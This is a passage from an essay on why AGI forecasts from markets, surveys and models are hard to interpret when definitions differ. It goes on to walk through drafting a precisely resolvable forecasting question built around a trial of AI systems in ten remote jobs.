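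Someone who reads the price in a newspaper needs a and b to infer the chance of AGI, and usually doesn't know them. A price of 41 cents implies a 40% chance with the lenient resolver but about 65% with the strict one. News about AI also moves prices less than it moves beliefs. If a new model raised the chance of AGI by 20 points, the price would rise by 13 cents with the lenient resolver and 11 cents with the strict one. And if traders learned that the strict resolver would replace the lenient one, the price would fall by 14 cents without any news about AI.

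Surveys can run into the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, and published its first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). On average, panelists predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled a "rapid" progress scenario. According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of that scenario, and corrected it after readers criticized it.

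The probability of a scenario and the share of a panel expected to choose it are easy to confuse but can differ a lot. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and that 75% of the panel would choose that scenario if it happened and 10% if it didn't. That panelist should forecast a share of 15% + 8%, or 23%. Another panelist might give rapid progress only a 5% chance but expect 80% of the panel to choose it if it happened and 20% if it didn't. The forecast is then 4% + 19%, also 23%. The first panelist thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the second does, but readers could not tell this from the published figure.

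### Do forecasters follow the fine print?

The damage ambiguity does depends partly on whether forecasters read the rules. If they all did, precise rules would fix most of these problems, even if the rules defined AGI oddly. But better rules would hardly change the forecasts if everyone answered from a general feeling about AGI.

The evidence on how carefully forecasters read the questions is mixed. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the strong list of tests to be passed about three years later than the weak one, so they were not entering the same date for anything called AGI. But the key factors that users listed for the Montezuma's Revenge question had little to do with the game, which suggests less careful reading.

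Researchers gave very different dates for tasks and occupations. They would have given nearly the same date for both if they had followed the definitions literally, or if they had answered from a general feeling about human-level AI. This suggests that wording does affect forecasts, but often through the examples and associations it brings to mind rather than the event it defines.

Forecasters can also disagree about resolution criteria they have read closely. Another Metaculus question concerns an AI that could build a programming system able to "write from scratch a deep-learning system capable of transcribing human speech". Some commenters argue that current models already qualify, because they can write a short training program that uses public data and a standard design. People who think "from scratch" requires a new design would disagree. The question's background section partly supports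 them, because it discusses AI that could improve on itself. A resolver who applied only the criteria might resolve the question yes for a system that falls far short of what the question's author was worried about.

### Questions that start after AGI

An unclear definition of AGI can also affect questions about what happens afterwards. In October 2026, the median forecast in Metaculus's series on the world "five years after AGI" was 39.7% for the American employment-to-population ratio, compared with about 60% in recent years. The median for annual world economic growth was 7.41%. Only 28 people had forecast employment and 35 had forecast growth, so these figures would be uncertain even if everyone agreed on what AGI means.

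When a question asks about economic growth five years after AGI, the definition of AGI determines both the kind of AI that exists when the five years begin and the calendar year in which they end. Suppose half the forecasters use an easy definition, expect AGI in 2027 and forecast 3% growth for 2032. The other half use a harder definition, expect AGI in 2030 and forecast 12% growth for 2035. The average forecast is 7.5%, even though everyone might agree that growth will be 3% in 2032 and 12% in 2035. The actual forecast has a similar spread, with half its probability between 3.38% and 11.6%. Differing definitions could explain that spread, but ordinary uncertainty about the economy could explain it equally well, and the published figures don't show how much comes from each.

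Another Metaculus question asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median forecast, from 357 forecasters, was 28.1 months. Adding this to the median date for weak AGI would put superintelligence in early January 2030, about ten months before the median date for the first "general AI".

This result has innocent explanations, since medians do not strictly add up in this way, different people answered the questions, and a superintelligent AI might not have a robot that could assemble the model car required by the strong question. But someone who combined the three figures into a timeline without knowing the questions' resolution rules would get a very strange sequence of events.

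The months question also depends on the date a resolver gives weak AGI, which can be earlier than the ruling under the weak question's rules. If superintelligence arrived in January 2030, the answer would be 24 months with weak AGI dated to January 2028, but 48 months if the resolver chose a system from January 2026, so a forecaster who correctly predicted when superintelligence would arrive could still be wrong by two years.

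Some questions about AGI depend less on the definition. Metaculus forecasters gave an 87% chance that a group within a for-profit corporation will develop the first AGI. Companies build nearly all the leading systems, so that figure would probably be high under any common definition. A question about employment depends more on it, because a system that can pass exams would affect employment very differently from one that can take over whole jobs.

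### Models with different targets

Forecasts from mathematical models have the same problem on a larger scale, because their builders often predict different events. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use, including systems that can do most economically valuable work, systems that can automate AI research, and "transformative AI", which causes economic or social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They sort the targets into three stages: a capability exists, people widely use it, and it measurably changes society.

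A technology's arrival and its economic effects can be far apart. After factories began to adopt electricity, American manufacturing took two to four decades to show broad gains in productivity. AI may spread much faster, because companies can deliver it over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

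Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model estimates when there will be enough computing power to train transformative AI, using the human brain as a reference point. Its median was around 2050, though analyses that use newer data give dates around 2030. Tom Davidson's model estimates how long the transition from human-level to far more capable AI would take once AI speeds up its own development. Comparing the "AGI forecasts" of Cotra, Davidson and the 2023 survey would therefore mean comparing a date for transformative AI, the length of a transition, and a date for machines that can do every task.

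Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts on sites like Metaculus probably date AGI too early, because a question needs a narrow target and narrow targets are easier to reach. This is true of a short list of exams, but not of a list that includes an unpopular Atari game or a particular model car.

Some forecasters have replaced AGI with a more specific term. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI and keep the world's best human team. This is clearer than AGI and focuses on a development the forecasters care about. But no company will face exactly that choice, so a resolver would have to guess which option a company would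 prefer.

### What sharp targets made possible

Sharper targets let forecasters find out that they were wrong. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Many came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd had joined in August 2025. The same panel whose scenario question had caused confusion also answered questions about benchmark scores and revenue:

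| Target | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
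| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concluded that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

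The results also helped Todd find two specific mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also had not fully appreciated that, at the bottom of a typical benchmark curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. After correcting both mistakes, Todd made more accurate forecasts. A forecaster could hardly learn anything so specific from a vague question about AGI, because a surprising answer might only mean that the resolver used a different definition.

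Some of the forecasts Todd graded were Todd's own, and the targets are not independent, since one burst of AI progress could beat several forecasts at once. Even with precise targets, graders must choose how to combine the scores. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of their scenario *AI 2027* with reality and found that progress on measurable targets had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%, and the median prediction gave 84%. These figures differ because of a choice of method, which Lifland and Kokotajlo could explain and readers could check.

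The larger limitation is that none of these targets is AGI. Todd had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical insights, and so gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. Todd underestimated AI progress on the benchmark and also misjudged what success on it would imply. Forecasters who use a benchmark as a substitute for AGI have to make a similar judgement about how the two are related.

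Asking many precise questions about different parts of the same future can reduce this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey with about half its questions on benchmarks related to AI research and the other half on effects such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, revenue and public opinion. Together, the questions could test a general view of where AI was heading, which no single question could do.

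### When a rough forecast is good enough

Vague forecasts may still be useful. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts have moved earlier under many definitions. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. Metaculus forecasts and forecasts from models based on computing power also moved earlier over a longer period. Even a reader who doesn't trust any of the dates can learn from this that informed people came to expect advanced AI sooner.

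This reply works as long as people's definitions stay roughly the same. If half the forecasters use the easy definition every year, a rise in the average from 50% to 60% must come from changes in what they expect. The reply fails if their definitions change. If standards for AGI rise along with AI's abilities, as in the threshold model, forecasts of "AGI" might hardly move while AI improves rapidly. The methods are also less independent than they look, because survey respondents, traders and modellers all read about the same new systems and often read one another's forecasts.

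Clearer definitions would not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. The target was fairly clear, so most of that disagreement was probably about AI rather than the definition. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

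Whether a vague forecast is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 under the easy definition and a 20% chance under the hard one. A government that would draw up an emergency plan if the chance were at least 10% should do so under either definition. But if it would redesign its school system only for a chance above 50%, it would have to find out which definition the forecasters had in mind.

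## How to write an AGI question that can be resolved

A resolver could not answer the question "Will there be a consensus by 2030 that AGI has been achieved?", although it is easy to understand in conversation. "By 2030" could mean by the end of 2029 or by the end of 2030, and the question doesn't specify who must agree or what counts as AGI. A writer can fix these faults one at a time, though most of the fixes have drawbacks.

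The date is the cheapest to fix. Metaculus has a checklist for new questions that calls for absolute dates, because someone who reads a question ten years later may not know what a relative date referred to. The question becomes:

> Will there be a consensus on or before December 31, 2030 that AGI has been achieved?

The same checklist warns against questions that depend on somebody saying particular words, unless those words are formal or well-defined. One of its bad examples is a question about when the losing candidate would concede the 2020 American presidential election. People under pressure to make a statement often choose vague words. Even when the rule is broad, forecasters then argue about whether the words count, as they did over Brockman's "we're there".

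The writer therefore has to decide whether the question is about AI or about people's opinion of it. A writer who cares about opinion should ask for a poll. One who cares about AI can drop the consensus:

> Will AGI exist on December 31, 2030?

This is shorter and no easier to resolve, because "AGI" is still in it.

### What to ask about instead of AGI

*Improving judgments of existential risk* lists the trade-off between rigour and relevance first among ten challenges for forecasters. A precise question may miss what people care about, which may be hard to define precisely. The best replacement for "AGI" depends on why the writer wanted to know about AGI.

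Someone worried that AI will speed up its own development could ask about automated AI research. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), from Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, uses the term "parity" for a milestone much like the Superhuman AI Researcher that Lifland and colleagues forecast. An earlier version of this milestone required that firing all the human technical staff at the leading AI company would slow the company down by 25% or less. The 25% threshold helps forecasters understand one another, but a resolver would still have to guess whether it had been met.

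The length of tasks that AI can complete is easier to measure. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave a 90% probability that by the end of March 2027 AI agents would be able to do software tasks that take people at least eight hours, with a success rate of at least 50%. The forecast is to be resolved using METR's evaluation "and/or other publicly available evaluations", so the resolver might be unable to decide the outcome if two evaluators disagreed.

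The success rate matters even more than the source. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that GPT-6's task length falls from 12 hours at 50% reliability to 70 minutes at 80%. A question with an eight-hour threshold would therefore resolve yes at 50% and no at 80%. The kind of task matters too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* covers software projects whose results are easy to check, and success on those may not carry over to work that only an experienced person can judge.

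Cotra proposes replacing AGI with the idea of a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It could exist only after people had deployed AI throughout the supply chain, so a highly capable system confined to a data centre would not qualify. Cotra considers this an advantage, expecting chip makers and AI companies to race to automate their work as soon as they can. Anyone who disagrees is disputing what will happen rather than how to define a term.

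Cotra thinks such a population might exist by early 2031 and probably will by early 2036. This target is excellent for exposing disagreement, because many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd. It is less good for resolving a question, because Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and nobody knows how replaceable the last few humans are. Removing those humans to see whether the AIs could manage without them would be unacceptable.

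A writer could instead ask about effects on the economy. A 2026 post, zeshen's shortform, discusses a bet on conditions such as whether the American college wage premium stays above 30% and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, stays below 0.60. Government statisticians publish such figures whatever happens to AI benchmarks. But a recession or a new tax law could also move them, so someone could lose the bet for reasons unrelated to AI.

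A question writer who is unsure which target to choose can ask experts which answers would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters in this way and collected 75 questions about AI risk. They then estimated how much information each answer would provide about whether AI will cause human extinction. A clear question can still score badly on this measure if neither a yes nor a no would change anyone's mind about that risk.

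For the worked example, suppose the writer runs a government employment agency and wants to know whether employers could soon give remote jobs to AI. The drop-in remote worker is then the natural target:

> Will an AI system be able to do remote jobs by December 31, 2030?

### Numbered definitions

A writer who cannot settle on one definition of AGI can ask about several. Parallel Forecast's *Open Problems* suggests labelling the definitions AGI.d1, AGI.d2 and AGI.d3 in an AI forecasting dictionary, a shared list of terms for question writers, so that two people who write "AGI.d2" mean the same thing. It also considers choosing a single definition, or replacing "AGI" with narrower terms.

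Some definitions contain numbers that a writer can vary. One that the dictionary takes from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, requires a computer system to outperform the median employee in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. The dictionary proposes writing this as HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000), so that readers can easily see which numbers have changed. The cost limit is very generous. If the employee costs $60,000 a year, a system that costs $600 million a year would still qualify, even though it would have no effect on employment.

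A threshold of 100% can be too strict. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* warns that asking when AI can automate 100% of jobs may give a very different date from asking about 99.999%, because a few odd jobs, such as "underwater basket weaving", could be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons.

Numbered definitions let readers see how much of a forecast depends on the definition. Their main drawback is the extra work. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, reports that one forecaster knew of at least five versions of "human-level AGI", and points out that bundles of similar questions take more effort to write and can be dull to forecast. Five questions may each get a fifth of the attention if the number of volunteers stays the same.

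Sempere also describes combining overlapping questions into an index. If forecasters give three definitions of AGI probabilities of 80%, 40% and 12%, the index is their average, 44%. That figure isn't the probability of any particular event, but a rise to 54% next year would show that expectations had changed, and readers could look up which definition was responsible. An index is useful for following a trend, but the employment agency needs the answer to one question.

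### Ten tasks, eight to pass

"Remote jobs" could mean one job or all of them, so the question still needs a pass mark. A bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage shows how one works. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow its twists and jokes, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters.
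2. Read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of the New York Times, without making things up.
4. Pick up almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert.
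7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, again almost unaided.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again almost unaided.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At these odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%, though only 54 people had taken part.

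Requiring a system to pass eight of the ten tasks, rather than all ten, makes the result depend much less on any single task. If the tasks were independent and equally likely to be passed, a system would need a 93% chance on each to have an even chance of passing all ten, but only about 74% to have an even chance of passing at least eight. The lower pass mark also means that one task nobody bothers to test can't prevent a pass by itself.

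It also hides how hard the list is. Marcus and Brundage describe four tasks as ones we might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as at the limit of human ability. A system that did all six easier tasks would still need to do two of the last four. Formalising proofs could be one of them, but the other would have to be a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the business research firm Forrester, objects with some justification that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

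On 3 September 2026, the day Astra launched, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. This was one bettor's opinion, and the bet's judges had not ruled.

A score of zero already looked hard to defend on some tasks. Astra had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar games, and had converted the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check. Neither result fully settles a task, because the games are simpler than most commercial ones, and Marcus and Brundage later clarified that the mathematics task should require success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas. Two people could therefore fairly disagree about whether the score was zero or two.

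Marcus and Brundage anticipated some of these disputes. They bar ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task. They suggest a budget of about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. They also want a task to count if AI could feasibly do it within that budget, even if no company has tried. This prevents a lack of commercial interest from deciding the bet, but the judges may have to decide whether AI could do a task that nobody has tried to make it do.

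Planned Obsolescence ran into that difficulty in August when scoring ten forecasts for 2026. One forecast was that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Two AI models helped with the scoring. One answered that this had probably happened but nobody had documented it, and the other answered that it had not happened. Another forecast gave AI only about a 20% chance of writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science venue. AI had proved the theorems needed for such a paper by then, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough, so the result of that forecast was also ambiguous.

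The safest remedy is to replace "be able to" with an actual attempt. The employment question becomes:

> Will an AI system do at least 8 of 10 listed remote jobs acceptably in a trial in September 2030?

### Judges with a fixed procedure

No list of tests for office work can entirely avoid judgement about what counts as "acceptably", but the question's writer can at least decide in advance who will judge and how. In 2016 two people bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat by a certain date. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, nobody had defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", and near the end of 2021 the bettors had to find an arbiter to decide what the bet meant. By then, each bettor knew which interpretation would win them the bet.

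A panel that will resolve a question should exist before the question opens. Forecasters need to know the members' names, since some experts are stricter than others, and the members should have no money at stake. The panel needs a rubric and a deadline for ruling. An odd number of voters avoids ties, and a quorum prevents two members from deciding while the others are away. If the members have to publish their reasons, other people can check that they followed the rubric. OpenAI and Microsoft announced almost none of these details for the panel that was to verify AGI.

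Having a panel vote reduces the effect of one member's mistakes, but it helps little when a rule divides the whole field. Suppose each of five members has an 80% chance of reading an unclear rule as most experts would. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will read it that way 94% of the time. But if experts themselves are split 55 to 45, the panel will side with the larger group only 59% of the time. A panel works best on a narrow question, such as whether a manager would keep this worker on.

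The panel also needs to know the question's purpose. *Systematizing Epistemics* recommends that a question's intent guide the ruling when ambiguity remains, especially when experts decide. A sentence stating the purpose is easy to add and gives the five panelists the same starting point.

### If opinion is the real interest

Some writers do want to know whether people will think AGI has arrived. A politician expecting public alarm is one example. They can keep the original question's subject and turn the consensus into a percentage:

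> Will at least 60% of respondents answer yes to "Does any AI system that exists today qualify as artificial general intelligence?" in a poll of 1,000 AI researchers in October 2030?

Survey respondents can't soften their answers the way an executive on a podcast can. The fine print would have to specify who counts as a researcher (for example, anyone who published at one of three named conferences in 2029), how the pollster will draw a random sample, and who pays for the survey. With 1,000 responses, random error would be only about three percentage points. Refusals are a bigger problem, because people who are excited about AGI may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

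How "don't know" answers are counted can easily decide the result. If 50% say yes, 30% say no and 20% don't know, the yes share is 50% of all respondents but 62.5% of those with an opinion, so the question above could resolve either way. The question writer should choose one denominator in advance. If the aim is to learn how people use the term "AGI", the pollster should leave it undefined. With a definition, the poll would measure what people believe about AI capabilities, and most respondents haven't run the tests.

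### Clauses that prevent later disputes

A question about when an AI will pass a test also depends on whether anyone runs the test. Parallel Forecast gives the example of a question on when an AI will be superhuman at the game Angry Birds. Few people were entering the yearly competition, so the answer depended mostly on whether somebody with enough money and skill would take an interest. One trader made the same complaint about the long Turing test in Manifold's market on the year of AGI, predicting that "there's no way such a test will actually be performed".

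The question should therefore name an organiser who has already secured the money. Metaculus once considered running an annual AGI benchmarking event, with new tasks each year that developers would not see beforehand and one-year forecasting questions. A commenter worried that a well-publicised contest would encourage developers to chase higher scores, speeding up AI, and Metaculus agreed the concern was valid. The objection is weaker if the tasks are ordinary office work, which companies already have strong reasons to automate.

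The rules should also specify the setup, since results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness, the software supporting the model, can change a score. For a trial of remote work, it is probably fairest to give the system whatever a new employee would get. The developer can supply its own harness but must use the same one for every job, and nobody may secretly help the system.

The writer should name a second source, or a person who will choose one, in case the first source never reports the result. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did so, but the question resolved no because the rules required confirmation from the American Department of Defense, which never came. Benchmark scores can also be unavailable. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines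 by 2026?* describes a bet in which one condition was a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, the collection of exam questions also used in Metaculus' strong question. Someone could lose such a bet just because developers had stopped publishing a score for each subject.

The question also needs a rule on whether unreleased systems count. On Manifold, dreev's AGI market allows them. A sensible way to include them without relying on a company's word is to let developers enter them in the trial on the same terms as everyone else.

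Finally, the writer has to specify when the question will be annulled. If the organiser runs out of money, a ruling of no would reward forecasters for predicting the organiser's finances. Annulment is fairer in that case, but the rules should not let a panel annul a result merely because it is strange or embarrassing, since that would give the panel the discretion that the other rules were meant to remove.

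### The final text

Metaculus' *Question Template* has separate sections for the title, context, criteria, primary and secondary sources, fine print and a log of changes. The finished question roughly follows this template. The letters in it stand for people, and "University U" stands for an institution. All of them would have to agree before the question opened.

> **Title:** Will an AI system pass a four-week trial in at least 8 of 10 remote jobs, starting in September 2030?
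>
> **Purpose:** This question is meant to show whether employers could give ordinary remote jobs to AI without redesigning them.
>
> **Resolution criteria:** The question resolves yes if one AI system passes at least 8 of these 10 jobs: bookkeeper, customer support agent, software developer, paralegal, technical writer, market research analyst, payroll clerk, translator, graphic designer, travel agent. It resolves no if University U completes the trial and no system does so.
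>
> **Trial:** From September 9 to October 4, 2030, each system does three placements in each job, for different test employers. Three managers who know the job read the record of each placement without knowing whether a person or an AI did the work. A system passes a placement if at least two of them would keep the worker on. It passes a job if it passes all three placements.
>
> **Human check:** Before the trial, five people with at least two years' experience do each placement. University U replaces any placement that fewer than four of them pass.
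>
> **Entrants:** University U tests three publicly available systems, which the panel chooses by August 1, 2030. Developers may enter other systems, released or not, by the same date if they let University U run them and publish the results.
>
> **Setup:** A system uses the same model and supporting software in every job. It gets the tools, documents and answers that a new employee would get, and no other human help. Running it costs at most $6,000 per placement, in 2026 dollars.
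>
> **Panel:** A, B, C, D and E settle disputes, with F and G as substitutes. Nobody on the panel works for an AI developer, owns shares in one or bets on this question. Five members vote, three votes decide, and the panel publishes its ruling and reasons by December 2, 2030. It interprets unclear rules according to the purpose above.
>
> **Sources:** The question is resolved using University U's report or, if it publishes none, the trial records.
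>
> **Replacements:** If University U withdraws, the panel appoints another organiser by March 1, 2030. Insurance claims handler replaces the first job that proves impossible to test, and copy editor replaces the next.
>
> **Annulment:** The panel annuls the question only if no organiser has completed the trial in ten jobs by November 15, 2030.
>
> **Changes:** Forecasting closes on September 8, 2030. The panel may explain a rule before then but may not change a number, a date or a job. It logs every explanation here.

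The title no longer mentions AGI. This follows another rule on Metaculus' checklist, that a title should match the criteria exactly. The change would also stop a newspaper from reporting the forecast as a probability of AGI.

The three placements per job test reliability. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of passing any one placement, which would make it a poor employee. With one placement per job, it would have a 38% chance of passing at least eight jobs. With three, all of which it must pass, the chance falls to about 0.4%. The stricter rule also makes it harder for a good system to pass. A system with a 95% chance on each placement, roughly as dependable as a good employee, would pass the whole trial 84% of the time instead of 99%. These figures assume that failures are independent. If a system's failures tend to fall in the same few jobs, its chance of passing will be higher.

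Thirty placements with five people each, for four weeks, come to 600 weeks of work. At $1,500 a week, the human check would cost $900,000 before paying the managers. A writer with less money could test five jobs with one placement each for $150,000 in wages, but the answer would be noisier. Asking about a benchmark that somebody else already runs is much cheaper. But Planned Obsolescence points out that tasks that are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI.

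### Three awkward cases

The first case is a system that passes every published test but is unreliable at work. Astra came close to full marks on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but, according to the AGI Society, scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, so the same system can easily have both excellent and mediocre results. Benchmark scores don't count in the trial, and a system that misses deadlines or invents invoices would probably fail at least one placement in many of the jobs.

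Four weeks may be too short, though. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. It paid the rent late, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months. A manager who saw only the first month might have kept using it. Under the rules above, a system that failed in its third month would count as a yes, though readers would at least expect that from the title. Extending each placement to 16 weeks would catch more such systems and raise the wage bill to $3.6 million.

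Suppose a company builds a system that could do all ten jobs but never releases it. This is realistic, since OpenAI used an internal model stronger than Astra for the Navier–Stokes proof. If the company enters the system in the trial, the question can resolve yes. Otherwise it resolves no, even if employees leak impressive accounts of what the system can do. Dreev leaned the same way on Manifold, preferring to wait until a system met the explicit criteria. This is the right answer for the employment agency, because employers can't hire a system they can't get. Someone worried about what a company might do with a secret system would need a different question, and probably a law giving inspectors access.

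The last case is a system that someone announces as AGI without any tests. After Huang did this in September, Fortune (2026) reported that one chief executive called him the "most credible referee", while Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. The resolver would not have to choose between these views, because an announcement does not affect how the question resolves.

Forrester's announcement was more careful, since the firm applied criteria it had published in August 2025. But its first stage of AGI requires only that a system work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision. Such a system could qualify as AGI under Forrester's criteria and still fail most of the placements, where it would get no more supervision than a new employee.
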